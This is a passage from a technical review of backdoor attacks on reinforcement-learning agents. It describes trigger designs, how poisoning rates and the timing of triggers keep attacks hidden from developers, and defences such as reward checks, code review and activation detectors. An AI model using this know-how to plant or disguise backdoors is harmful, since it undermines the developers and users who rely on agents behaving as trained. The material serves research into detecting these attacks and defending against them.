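The agent has to remember the last few job sizes and, once the pattern is complete, keep making bad assignments for three to seven steps. Each job in the pattern has a plausible size, so checking one observation at a time would not reveal the trigger. Checking the differences between successive job sizes might work better. Three of the four triggers required a jump about three times as large as the typical difference between two jobs, assuming that the trigger and the job sizes use the same units. Such jumps are rare in ordinary traffic, so a monitor could flag them, but only if its designers knew to check differences.

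On average, the backdoored agent kept 97.8% of a clean agent's performance without the trigger, and the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time. The attack has no target action, and Yu and colleagues count it as successful if performance falls after the pattern appears, so this success rate isn't comparable to most others in the literature.

The pattern and the attack were each kept under ten steps because an LSTM must be larger and train for longer to remember more. The most complicated of the four patterns, which included an if-then condition, took the longest to learn.

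### An opponent's moves

In a two-player game, part of what an agent sees depends on its opponent. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) used this to activate a backdoor without tampering with the victim's observations. Simulated robots with two or four legs race each other to a line, block each other or wrestle, and the trigger is an opponent that stands still for a short time. *BACKDOORL* assumes that a malicious developer trains the victim and then supplies it to the user. SCAB, the attack in which an opponent loses on purpose, also uses legal moves as its trigger, but it plants the backdoor through play.

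They first trained one policy to win and another to lose as fast as possible. They then recorded games in which the victim played the winning policy until it saw the trigger and the losing policy afterwards, and trained an LSTM to copy the recorded actions. This is behaviour cloning, so they planted the backdoor much as they would in a classifier. But here the victim has to recognise the trigger from its opponent's behaviour and then remember it.

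The length of the agent's memory limits the attack. According to Wang and colleagues, an LSTM's memory fades over hundreds of steps, so they wanted a policy that loses quickly. Their policy lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than a robot that did nothing. A single frame would show an opponent in an ordinary pose, and even a person watching the whole game might mistake the pause for hesitation.

The table shows how often the victim won and lost. The remaining games were ties.

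| Game | Wins without trigger | Wins with trigger | Losses without trigger | Losses with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four legs | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal, two legs | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

Wang and colleagues write that the trigger raised the victim's failure rate by 4% to 33%. That range leaves out the two-legged race, where the victim lost far less often with the trigger because 69.3% of games ended in a tie. This result would satisfy an attacker who wanted to stop the victim from winning, but one who wanted to win would have done better by playing normally.

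The baselines come from two normal agents playing each other, so they don't show how a clean agent would do against an opponent that stands still. In the races, a pause by the opponent should help a clean agent, so the backdoor's effect may be larger than it looks. In Sumo, a robot has to touch its opponent to win, so a pause might produce some ties even without a backdoor.

Longer pauses made the attack more effective but were easier to notice. In the four-legged race, the victim won 40.9% of games with a pause of five steps and 5.0% with a pause of 100 steps. Further training on ordinary games weakened the backdoor in three of the four games but did not remove it. With the trigger present, the victim's win rate rose by 7 to 15 percentage points in those three games and fell by 5 points in the other.

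*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents* applies the same idea to self-driving cars, with the paths of one or more other vehicles as the trigger. Ordinary traffic could produce a similar path by chance, so the attack also includes training data with paths that resemble the trigger but must not activate the backdoor.

### Ordinary features of the task

Ashcraft and Karra (2021) distinguish simple triggers from in-distribution triggers in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*. A simple trigger is a pattern that could never appear in the environment's own observations, such as a grey square in the corner of an Atari screen, while an in-distribution trigger is one that the environment can produce by itself.

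A demonstration of this idea uses a small maze where the agent has to reach a green square without stepping in lava. Some mazes contain an extra strip of lava, and the trigger is a cross or a "T" formed by this strip and the main river of lava. When this pattern appears, the backdoored agent walks into the lava. The agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the pattern and went to the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

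This agent needed no memory, because the whole pattern was visible at once. The trigger would therefore appear in a single-frame check, but the check would have no basis for flagging it, since every square is a legitimate part of the maze. A filter that removes unfamiliar patterns from observations has the same problem.

Supervised models can also have in-distribution triggers. Yang and colleagues mention a face-recognition backdoor triggered by a particular pair of sunglasses, which could also appear in an ordinary photo. But an agent's environment offers many more combinations of positions, speeds and colours that could serve as triggers, and the agent's own movement can produce some of them.

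A trigger that the environment can produce on its own may appear while the user is testing the agent, so the pattern has to be rare as well as ordinary. The proofs for SleeperNets and Daze don't cover such triggers, because they assume that no triggered state occurs in the normal task. In the lava maze, the same square has to be deadly in the user's task and rewarding in the attacker's. The agent can't do well at both tasks, so it does worse at the user's whenever the pattern appears by chance.

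### One compromised agent in a team

When several agents work together, a backdoor in one can ruin the whole group's work. Ashcraft and Karra tested this in Pursuit, a game in which four agents must surround a fifth that moves at random. They took one trained pursuer and trained it further, rewarding it for standing one step away from completing the capture and penalizing it for completing the capture. The other three pursuers were unchanged, and a defender who examined them would have found nothing wrong.

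Ashcraft and Karra report that the altered agent often reached the position just before a capture but did not complete it. They give the agent's reward under the altered rules but not the number of captures the team lost. The example is closer to policy replacement than to a hidden backdoor, because its trigger arises whenever a hunt is about to succeed and the team's owner would soon notice the repeated failures.

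In *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack Against Cooperative Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) also attack a whole team through a single agent. They criticise earlier attacks on teams for using fixed visual triggers, relying on an extra network or planting a backdoor in every member. An attack that needs only one compromised agent is more practical, for example when a team combines agents from different suppliers.

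### When a wrong action costs nothing

Unlike a wrong label, a wrong action changes the states that follow. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2023) argues that this makes backdoors in agents more hazardous, because one wrong action can lead to a state from which the agent earns little reward.

A single triggered action can cause damage that extends over many steps, but whether it does depends on the state. Suppose the warehouse robot will earn a reward of 10 for a delivery three steps from now. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The trigger makes it step left once, and then it acts as well as it can.

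| Where the trigger appears | Effect of one step left | Return afterwards | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | Another route of the same length | 7.29 | 0 |
| Narrow aisle | The robot backs out and arrives two steps late | 5.90 | 1.39 |
| Beside an open stairwell | The robot falls | 0 | 7.29 |

The robot takes the target action every time, so the attack success rate is 100% in all three places, even though the resulting loss ranges from none to total.

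Suppose that 95 of every 100 places are open floor and the other five are beside a stairwell. One trigger at a random moment causes an average loss of 0.05 × 7.29, or about 0.36. If the attacker keeps the trigger on for 20 steps and each step has the same 5% risk, the robot's chance of falling is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The harm grows because the attacker has 20 chances to hit a bad moment, though no single mistake is any worse.

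The general rule follows from the definitions of value and return. If the agent acts optimally whenever the trigger is absent, its average loss is

the sum, over all triggered steps t, of γᵗ × [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, a⁺)],

where V and Q are the values under the best policy and a⁺ is the target action. Each triggered step contributes the difference between the best action and the target action in the state where it happens. In the table, these differences are 0, 1.39 and 7.29.

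Mistakes can still compound, because an early one helps determine the state in which the next one happens. Suppose the robot is on open floor, one step to the right of a position beside the stairwell. If a trigger makes it step left once, it can walk on safely from there. If a second trigger immediately makes it step left again, it falls and the delivery fails. The same two triggers might do no harm if they were far apart, because the robot could move away from the stairwell before the second one.

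Yu and colleagues saw a milder form of this in the cloud scheduler. Response times soon returned to normal after one attack. But when a second attack followed closely, jobs delayed by the first were still queued, and response times rose further.

### Time to failure in Breakout

In the Breakout test described earlier, Kiourti and colleagues switched the trigger on at a random moment and counted the states until the player lost a life. This "time to failure" averaged 24 to 26 states for agents with targeted backdoors and 723 for a clean agent.

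These figures show that the backdoor can end a life quickly, but also that most of the wrong actions mattered little. The agents took the target action almost every time, so losing one life took roughly two dozen successful activations. About 20 states passed between hits of the ball, and the agents typically failed the first or second time it came back. Standing still or drifting before then often did no harm.

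The time to failure varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 12 states for both targeted attacks, which is consistent with the result depending on where the ball was when the trigger came on. Since the trigger stayed on until the player failed, the test doesn't show what one isolated activation would do, though it probably would have done nothing in most states.

Kiourti and colleagues also planted an untargeted backdoor, which makes the agent act at random. This backdoor has no target action, so the usual attack success rate doesn't apply. Its time to failure was 20 states, slightly shorter than for the targeted attacks.

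### Choosing the moments that matter

An attacker who knows which states are dangerous can do the same damage with fewer activations. *BadRL*, by Cui and colleagues, defines the "attack value" of a state as the return lost by taking the target action there instead of the best action, the same difference as in the rule above. Both during training and after deployment, the attack adds the trigger only in states whose attack value is among the highest seen so far. The paper gives the start of a Breakout game as an example of a moment not worth attacking.

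Cui and colleagues compared BadRL with TrojDRL and with BadRL-CE, a variant that designs its trigger differently. They altered 0.002% or 0.003% of training steps, about a tenth of the rate in the original TrojDRL experiments. The table gives the attack success rate, then the share of a clean agent's return that the backdoored agent lost when the attacker used the trigger.

| Game | BadRL | BadRL-CE | TrojDRL |
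|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100%, lost 100% | 100%, lost 59.3% | 99.4%, lost 87.8% |
| Breakout | 100%, lost 84.9% | 0.4%, lost 20.1% | 26.8%, lost 3.1% |
| Q*bert | 100%, lost 75.9% | 100%, lost 58.1% | 35.3%, lost 5.4% |
| Space Invaders | 100%, lost 76.1% | 89.7%, lost 49.7% | 15.9%, lost 32.6% |

In Breakout, BadRL showed the trigger in only 0.47% of states and still removed most of the agent's return. Pong gives the fairest comparison with TrojDRL because both backdoors worked almost every time there. BadRL did more damage with the trigger in 4.7% of states than TrojDRL did with the trigger in 12.5%.

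In the other games, the comparison does not separate two causes. With so little poisoning, TrojDRL's backdoor often failed to work at all. TrojDRL also applied the trigger at test time in one unbroken run of states, which may have fallen in a harmless part of the game, while BadRL applied it at selected moments.

Picking the right steps requires more from the attacker. Cui and colleagues assume access to a simulator of the clean task, which the attacker can use to estimate the value of each action. After deployment, the attacker also has to track the agent's state and insert the trigger at one of those steps. An attacker who leaves a trigger object on a warehouse floor can't control when the robot sees it, and the robot may pass it where a wrong turn is harmless.

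A later paper, *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also poisons the most influential steps of training. It reports attack success near 100% in 12 Atari games with normal performance intact. A defender can conclude that the trigger works, but how much return the agent loses would still depend on when an attacker used it.

### Isolated triggers and bursts

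Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, provide the most direct test of whether agents recover. They poisoned 5% of the recorded data for three simulated robots, choosing the steps where a trained network's value estimates had the largest errors and giving each a harmful action and a high reward. They then compared triggers at regular intervals with a single burst that began at a random step.

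The table shows how much each robot's return fell when the trigger was present, as a percentage of its return without the trigger. The percentages come from the average returns of agents trained with conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm that assigns low values to actions unlike those in the dataset.

| When the trigger appeared | Walker2d | Hopper | Half Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 50 steps | 7% | 1% | 10% |
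| Every 20 steps | 8% | 29% | 22% |
| Every 10 steps | 87% | 98% | 39% |
| 5 steps in a row | 42% | 32% | 2% |
| 10 steps in a row | 48% | 36% | 4% |
| 20 steps in a row | 48% | 35% | 8% |

When Walker2d, a two-legged robot, took one wrong action every 20 steps, its return fell only slightly, from 3,430 to 3,166. With one wrong action every 10 steps, its return fell to 452. Doubling the number of triggers therefore made the loss more than ten times as large, presumably because the next wrong action came before the robot had regained its balance.

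The total number of triggered steps therefore explains little of the damage. An episode in these tasks lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a trigger every 50 steps gives about 20 triggered steps, the same as the longest burst. Walker2d's return fell by 7% when those steps were spread out and by 48% when they were consecutive. Gong and colleagues found the same pattern with their own backdoor, BAFFLE, when they compared 20 consecutive triggers with 20 spread evenly.

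In Half Cheetah, by contrast, a burst of 20 wrong actions reduced the reward by only 8%, slightly less than the same number spread out. The rules of the tasks probably explain much of this difference. In Walker2d and Hopper, the episode ends when the robot falls, so it earns no more reward. Half Cheetah has no such rule, so the robot can recover and keep earning reward.

The fall would also explain why longer bursts did little extra harm to Walker2d, since a robot that has already fallen can't lose any more return. If a burst always knocked the robot over and began at a random point in a full-length episode, the robot would lose half its return on average. The measured losses of 42% to 48% are close to that, so five wrong actions were apparently almost enough to cause the full loss.

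Zhao and colleagues measured returns but not how often the agents took the harmful action. The small losses in Half Cheetah could therefore mean that the agent recovered well or that the trigger often failed. The 39% loss with a trigger every 10 steps suggests the backdoor worked at least some of the time.

The results show that acting in sequence doesn't always amplify harm. The effects of isolated errors often fade, particularly when the agent has time to correct them. Errors do much more damage if they come close together or push the agent into a state it can't recover from. To know the worst case, an owner has to find those states, and an average over randomly timed triggers won't reveal them.

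### Why attack success and harm disagree

Cui and colleagues argue that attack success rate alone can't measure an attack on an agent, and their results illustrate this. In Q*bert, BadRL and BadRL-CE both made the agent take the target action every time, but one reduced its return by 75.9% and the other by 58.1%. In Breakout, TrojDRL had a far higher success rate than BadRL-CE, 26.8% against 0.4%, but did far less harm.

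An attack can have a high success rate but reduce the agent's return only slightly, because every triggered state counts equally toward the success rate, while the loss of return depends heavily on a few of them.

A backdoor can have a low success rate and still cause a large loss, because the success rate counts only the target action and the trigger can cause other bad moves. BadRL-CE designs its trigger in much the same way as an adversarial example, to confuse the agent's choice of action, so the agent may make a bad move that isn't the target action. The untargeted backdoor in Breakout did all its damage through such moves.

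Researchers also measure the loss against different baselines. Cui and colleagues compare the triggered agent with a clean agent, so their figures include any harm that the poisoning did to ordinary performance. In Breakout, BadRL-CE's agent lost 5.4% of a clean agent's return without the trigger and 20.1% with it, so the trigger added only about 15 points. In Q*bert, TrojDRL's agent lost 22.0% without the trigger and 5.4% with it. The trigger seems to have made that agent play better, or else chance differences between games were larger than the effect of the attack.

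A low return with the trigger can also overstate the backdoor's effect. In Hopper, Zhao and colleagues' version of BAFFLE reduced the return to 29 when the trigger appeared every 10 steps, slightly lower than the 33 with CS-GBA. But the agent poisoned with BAFFLE earned only 951 without the trigger, about half of what a clean agent earns. Much of its weakness didn't depend on the trigger, so its owner could have found it by running the agent normally.

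## How little of the training people inspect

Developers can catch a badly made backdoor by running the agent normally, because the poisoning has also damaged its ordinary performance. A better-made one passes that test. The developer would then have to look for it in the training experience, meaning the states, actions and rewards that the agent learned from. There is an argument that people would rarely find it there, which would make backdoors in agents harder to detect, though not harder to plant or more damaging. The argument has four premises:

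- Training produces millions of steps, and people view almost none of them.
- A step has no correct label, so a person who does look at a tampered one may see nothing wrong.
- Developers mostly watch the agent's return, which the attacker tries to leave unchanged.
- Simulators often include deliberate randomness, which makes odd frames and odd events look normal.

### Millions of steps

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues trained their simulated robots for 2 million steps each and their Pacman agents for 40 million. Kiourti and colleagues trained Atari agents for 80 million steps, which typically took 2.4 hours. An Atari agent usually chooses about 15 actions per second of game time, so a person watching at normal speed would need about 62 days to see the whole run. Developers who train agents for real robots may run hundreds or thousands of simulations at once.

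The experience may also be gone before anyone thinks to check it. PPO, the learning algorithm in many of these experiments, discards each batch of experience after training on it, so developers can inspect it later only if they recorded it separately.

This evidence is indirect. It shows that nobody could watch all of the training, but not how much of it developers watch. They could check a random sample instead of watching everything.

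### What a sample of 1,000 steps would contain

If an attacker has altered a share β of the steps, a random sample of n steps contains nβ altered ones on average. The chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to three published poisoning rates.

| Poisoning rate | Example | Expected in 1,000 steps | Chance of at least one | Steps needed for a 95% chance |
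|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Daze, simulated robots | 10 | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.025% | TrojDRL, Atari games | 0.25 | 22% | about 12,000 |
| 0.0006% | SleeperNets, Bitcoin trading | 0.006 | 0.6% | about 500,000 |

At two seconds per step, a reviewer would need about 10 minutes to have a 95% chance of seeing a step altered by Daze, just under seven hours for TrojDRL, and about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, for SleeperNets. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every altered step. Recognising only half of them would reduce the chance of finding TrojDRL in 1,000 steps from 22% to 12%.

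The lowest rate arose because Rathbun and colleagues, in *SleeperNets*, stopped tampering whenever the attack success rate stood at 100%. The altered steps were therefore not spread evenly over training, and a reviewer would have a better chance of finding one by sampling from the periods before the backdoor was reliable. But even if all the tampering fell in the first tenth of training, a sample of 1,000 steps from that tenth would have only a 6% chance of including an altered step.

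Attacks become unreliable if they alter too few training steps. In Q\*bert, the inception attack Q-Incept succeeded 98.3% of the time when Rathbun and colleagues altered 0.03% of the steps, or 4,500 out of 15 million. At 0.01%, or 1,500 steps, it succeeded only 21.1% of the time.

The large number of steps does little to hide Daze in the robot tasks. In Half Cheetah, the simulator interfered with about 3% of all steps, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 30 affected steps. An attack at that rate stays hidden only if the reviewer sees the interference and doesn't recognise it.

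### Recognising a tampered step

A person checking training data can see that a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is an error, but a record of the warehouse robot turning left at the junction doesn't look wrong, because agents often try poor actions while they learn. Kiourti and colleagues faced this problem when they considered retraining a backdoored agent on corrected data. They had no correct actions to train it on, because the agent outputs only a probability for each action. After an inception attack, the altered record even looks like a success, since it shows a left turn followed by a high return.

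However, each step also includes a reward and a next state. In many tasks, the rules determine the correct reward for a given state and action, and limit which states can follow. A program with a trusted copy of those rules can check both. Without a label, it is therefore hard to judge the agent's choice, but much easier to catch tampered rewards or dynamics.

The trigger may also reveal the attack. In most of the Atari experiments, it is a pattern that never appears in the normal game, and a person who paused on a frame containing it would probably notice it. A trigger made from ordinary features, such as the cross of lava in Ashcraft and Karra's maze, would be much harder to spot.

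*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) tested whether ten people could tell when an attacker had altered what a trained agent observed. They flagged ordinary attacks more than 80% of the time, but flagged only 32.4% of "illusory" attacks, which keep the altered observations consistent with how the environment normally behaves. The study was small and did not involve backdoors, but it suggests that people notice events that break the environment's rules more readily than false but plausible ones. The participants also knew to look for attacks, unlike a developer glancing at a training run.

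People can miss faults in an agent's behaviour too. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, cite an experiment by Olson and colleagues in which an agent played Space Invaders without being able to see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw counterfactual states, which are altered game screens that would have led the agent to act differently. A backdoor would be harder to identify this way because, unlike that flaw, which was always present, it doesn't affect the agent's behaviour until the trigger appears.

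### Watching the return

Developers usually follow training through a learning curve, a graph of the agent's return over time. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024), a collection of tracked experiments, describes such curves as a common way to show progress and notes that researchers often smooth them. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the overwhelming majority of research in the field has focused on how well an agent solves its task. Both works describe what researchers do, and companies may monitor more.

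Attackers plan for victims who check the training curve. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues assume that the victim sees the return during training, so they count an attack as successful only if the poisoned agent's return curve matches a clean agent's.

At low poisoning rates, an attacker can fairly easily keep the recorded return close to that of a clean training run. At TrojDRL's rate, the trigger appears on average in one step per four episodes of 1,000 steps. Replacing a reward between −1 and 1 with +1 or −1 changes it by at most 2, so the tampering itself shifts the recorded return by at most 0.5 per episode on average.

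Returns also vary widely without any attack. In the tests for *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, clean Pacman agents had an average return of 629 with a standard deviation of 237, and clean Frogger agents had an average of 380 with a standard deviation of 89. A developer who trained a single Frogger agent and got 300 would have little reason to suspect an attack.

### Randomness as cover

Simulated images and physics never quite match the real world, so developers often vary the simulator at random during training to teach the agent to cope with differences. This domain randomisation may involve changing colours and lighting, adding noise to the sensors or disturbing the agent's actions.

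Rathbun and colleagues argue that a malicious developer could hide Daze among these disturbances. Their robot's depth camera had a fault that made parts of the image read zero when a bright object was in view. A simulator that imitated this fault would show the agent blank patches for a legitimate reason, so a frame with a trigger would not stand out. The random actions that Daze uses as punishment also resemble the disturbances that developers add to make agents more robust.

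The argument is plausible, but Rathbun and colleagues did not test it. They show example images and leave the details of hiding the attack to future work. The argument also applies mainly to robots. Atari games don't normally have faulty sensors, so a strange patch in the corner of the screen has no innocent explanation.

Even in a heavily randomised simulator, Daze leaves a pattern that a developer with good records could look for. After seeing the trigger, the agent loses control only if it takes an action other than the target action. Ordinary disturbances don't depend on whether the agent has just responded to a trigger with the target action. Rathbun and colleagues agree that defenders need methods of this kind, but expect it to be difficult to avoid false alarms.

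### Why "stealth" usually means unchanged return

Papers on these attacks often call them stealthy, but this usually means only that the agent's return is close to a clean agent's when the trigger is absent.

In the first paper on the subject, Kiourti and colleagues described stealth more broadly. They wrote that besides preserving performance, an attacker should alter as few states as possible and keep rewards within their normal range. Later papers turned the performance requirement into a formula and treated the others separately. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge in *SleeperNets* that stealth has several possible definitions, and in their paper on inception that the most relevant one can vary between applications. They chose unchanged return because it was already established and well defined. Every task has a return, so researchers can also use it to compare attacks across games, robots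 and trading.

The formula averages the absolute difference in value between the backdoored and clean agents over all states. The experiments use a weaker test, the average return of whole episodes from their normal starting points. An agent that got much worse in a few rarely visited states could still do well on this test. Similarly, the detectors in BadNets kept their average accuracy even though one of them got worse at speed-limit signs.

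Tampering can leave other signs even when the return is unchanged. The trigger may be visible in the data, the rewards may be impossible, or the agent may reach the same return by a different route. Training may also slow down. On the same desktop computer, Rathbun and colleagues measured 1,038 steps per second in Q\*bert with SleeperNets and 730 with Q-Incept, which trains its own network. At those speeds, 15 million steps take 4.0 and 5.7 hours. A developer who knew how long training normally took might question the delay, but Rathbun and colleagues expect an attacker could recover much of the lost speed by training the two networks in parallel.

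Franzmeyer and colleagues define detectability differently, by how far the whole sequence of observations and actions departs from its normal distribution. In their example, a task starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time. An attacker who always reports the wrong state makes A appear two thirds of the time, and anyone who keeps count will notice. An attacker who always misreports A but misreports B only half the time makes A appear in ½ × ⅔ = ⅓ of episodes, as often as usual. This undetectable attack lowers the expected return from 1 to 1/6.

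That attack would fail the usual stealth test for backdoors, which measures only return. Conversely, most backdoor attacks would do badly on Franzmeyer and colleagues' measure during training. The proofs for SleeperNets, inception and Daze all assume that triggered states never occur in the ordinary task, so a detector that could distinguish exactly between possible and impossible states would need only one triggered state to detect the attack. Nobody has such a detector for camera images, but a developer could write one for a simple grid or a table of numbers.

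### Checking every reward

A computer can examine steps that people never will. In their paper on inception, Rathbun and colleagues describe a very simple check. If L is the lowest reward the task can give and U the highest, flag any reward r for which

r < L or r > U.

An automated check for rewards outside the allowed limits flags the spikes that TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced in Q\*bert, which reached +6 and −5 against a genuine range of 0 to 1. It never raises a false alarm because no genuine reward can fall outside the limits. It also covers the whole run, so a low poisoning rate doesn't protect the attack. This is a strong objection to the argument that backdoors escape notice because people inspect little of the training, since a few lines of code can find attacks that would take a human reviewer weeks to find.

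The check is less reliable in some circumstances:

- **Small tampered rewards.** The original TrojDRL attack uses only +1 and −1. In Q\*bert, the check would flag the −1 but not the +1. In Pong, where losing a point costs 1, it would flag neither.
- **Unknown limits.** A developer who estimates L and U from the rewards seen so far will get a false alarm whenever the agent first earns a new highest or lowest reward.
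- **Wide limits.** In the simulated intersection from *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, a collision costs 100 and reaching the goal earns 200. An attacker could use any reward between those values on an ordinary step without setting off the check.

The check tests whether a reward is possible somewhere in the task. Q-Incept always passes this check because it gives only the highest or lowest reward that the agent has already received, even when that reward is wrong for the step. In Q\*bert, its rewards were indistinguishable from normal ones. Daze doesn't change how rewards are calculated, so a check on rewards can't detect it.

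A stricter check would recalculate each step's reward from the original state and action, then compare it with the stored reward. Rathbun and colleagues note that rewards are single numbers and probably deterministic, which makes such a check easy to build. It should expose Q-Incept wherever the attack has changed a reward. Comparing the stored actions with those the agent sent should expose more of the tampering. Q-Incept rewrote the action on roughly half of its poisoned steps in most tasks, and on about 87% by the end of training in CAGE-2. Both comparisons need a record that the attacker can't edit, and Rathbun and colleagues did not test either.

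### Reading the simulator's code

Developers can also inspect the program that produces the experience, as Rathbun and colleagues recommend for Daze. Unlike with sampling, the poisoning rate makes no difference, because code that adds a trigger once in a million steps is about as long as code that adds one at every step. Daze must also compare the agent's action with a target, which ordinary domain randomisation doesn't need to do. A reviewer who looks for that comparison has a fair chance of finding it, unless the attacker has disguised it well or the program that runs differs from the published code.

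Reviewing the simulator's code doesn't help against every attack. SleeperNets and Q-Incept alter the agent's stored experience from elsewhere on the training computer, so that code would be clean. A recorded dataset or a downloaded agent may come with no simulator to review.

### Supervised datasets also go unread

People mostly can't look through large modern datasets, although the contrast with supervised learning assumes that they look at the labelled images. LAION-400M, a public dataset cited in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), has 400 million pairs of images and text, five times the number of steps in Kiourti and colleagues' training runs. Looking at each pair for two seconds would take 25 years without a break. As its title indicates, the paper treats poisoning such datasets as a practical threat.

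Inspecting the training data doesn't always reveal an attack either. *Poison Frogs* (2018), by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, describes clean-label poisoning, in which the altered training images have correct labels. The attack is meant to make a network misclassify one particular image, without a trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* applied the idea to backdoors a year later. A reviewer who compares each image with its label will find nothing wrong, just as a reviewer may find nothing wrong with an agent's left turn.

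The other two premises also have counterparts in supervised learning, so the two fields differ in degree. Developers of classifiers watch accuracy, which a backdoor leaves largely unchanged. They also often crop, rotate or recolour training images at random, which could make a strange patch look less suspicious.

A published image dataset stays the same, so many people can examine it over several years and find the poison with methods invented later. An agent's experience usually exists for a short time on one developer's computer. Recorded datasets for offline reinforcement learning are closer to image datasets, because anyone with a copy can check them again. Most image attacks also still use wrong labels, which are easier to recognise than wrong actions.

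### Where an hour of inspection goes furthest

Nobody has measured how many backdoors each kind of inspection finds per hour, so any ranking of them is a matter of judgement. Automatic checks on rewards should probably come first. A range check takes minutes to write and covers every step. Recalculating rewards and comparing stored actions with a separate log take longer, but could also catch attacks that stay within the normal range.

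For anyone using a simulator from an unfamiliar source, the next few hours are probably best spent reviewing its code, especially the parts that change observations or override actions. Like the reward checks, a code review works even when the attack rarely intervenes and the trigger looks natural. It can also find attacks that don't change the rewards, such as Daze.

People who inspect individual steps should use a program to choose them. Suppose a program ranks all steps by how unusual they are, and every triggered step falls in the top 1%. A sample of 1,000 steps from that group would contain 25 altered by TrojDRL on average, compared with 0.25 in a random sample of all steps. At the lowest SleeperNets rate, the chance of seeing at least one altered step would rise from 0.6% to 45%. The gain depends entirely on triggered steps ranking high, and a trigger made from ordinary features might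 not rank as unusual.

A good replay tool makes each inspection more useful. *GlyphBench* (2026), a set of games for training language models, includes a replay tool that lines up observations, actions and rewards, so a reviewer can see what the agent did and what followed. Tools that try to explain an agent's decisions might also help, but Rachum and colleagues point out that nobody has directly compared how well they help people repair faulty agents. Their proposed benchmark would do this, but it has no results yet and its planned faults don't include backdoors.

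Watching random episodes is probably the least efficient way to find a backdoor, but it is good at finding ordinary faults. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, all 1,024 episodes in one run ended after a single turn, and developers who read them found that the software was misinterpreting the agent's commands. Anyone who opened a single episode could have seen that something was wrong, whereas TrojDRL altered only one step in 4,000.

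## Which defences for classifiers carry over

Developers who can't find a backdoor by inspecting the training data can use automatic defences, most of them designed for image classifiers. Five are especially well known. Spectral signatures and activation clustering search the training data for poisoned examples, Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger from the trained network, STRIP tests inputs while the network is running, and fine-pruning tries to remove the backdoor. If all five worked as well on agents as on classifiers, backdoors in agents would be no harder to find or remove.

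Kiourti and colleagues tested two defences in reinforcement learning, activation clustering and Neural Cleanse, and Neural Cleanse found one of the two kinds of backdoor they tried it on. They argued against spectral signatures without testing them, and only cited fine-pruning. This evidence is narrower than their conclusion that the defences available in 2019 are not effective in reinforcement learning.

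### Separating poisoned steps from clean ones

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both use activations, the numbers a network's neurons produce for a given input. The defender records the last layer's activations for every training example and compares examples with the same label.

With spectral signatures, the defender finds the direction in which these activations vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it. This works if the poisoned examples cause most of that variation. Suppose a share ε of the examples with one label are poisoned, and their average activations lie at a distance d from the clean average. The poisoning then adds

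ε(1 − ε)d²

to the variance along the line between the two averages. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, it adds 0.0475d². Now take an agent that chooses each of four actions equally often over TrojDRL's 80 million training steps. The version of the attack that forces actions makes the agent take the target action in about 10,000 triggered steps, or 0.05% of all the steps with that action. The poisoning then adds only 0.0005d², so the triggered steps would have to lie almost ten times as far from the clean ones to stand out as clearly. A classifier with so few poisoned images would pose the same problem, provided that the backdoor still worked.

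In activation clustering, the defender sorts the activations for each label into groups. The defender assumes that a backdoored network gives the target label for different reasons depending on whether the trigger is present, so the poisoned examples should form a separate group.

Kiourti and colleagues tried this on an agent with a targeted backdoor, and the defence failed. One explanation is that 20,000 poisoned steps among 80 million are too few to form a group. They also found that the agent seemed to choose the target action for two reasons even without the trigger. The warehouse robot, for example, might turn left to reach a shelf or to avoid a person. Sorting its left turns into two groups would separate the turns toward shelves from the turns away from people, and the triggered turns would end up in whichever group they resembled more.

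A test with 10% of the steps poisoned supports the second explanation. Poisoned steps were now plentiful, but they still fell inside one of the clean groups. They formed a separate group under one setting of the method, but Kiourti and colleagues could recognise that group only because they already knew which steps they had poisoned.

Images with the same label can also fall into several natural groups, such as breeds of dog. But wrong labels make a group of poisoned images easier to recognise than a group of poisoned actions.

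Both methods require the training data, so someone who outsourced the training can't use them. A user who trained the agent in somebody else's simulator could, but only if they saved the agent's experience during training.

### Activations compared with a clean baseline

A trigger can still leave a trace in the network even though activation clustering fails. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) studied a backdoored agent that navigates a small grid with lava in it. The trigger was a cross made of lava squares, much like the one Ashcraft and Karra used. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent and a clean one both reached the goal in about 95% of 1,000 episodes. Many neurons in the backdoored agent behaved clearly differently when the trigger was in view than when the goal was in view.

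Vyas and colleagues used this to build a simple detector. They recorded each neuron's normal range over 10,000 episodes in a clean environment, then flagged any episode in which too many neurons left that range. The best version detected 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without it.

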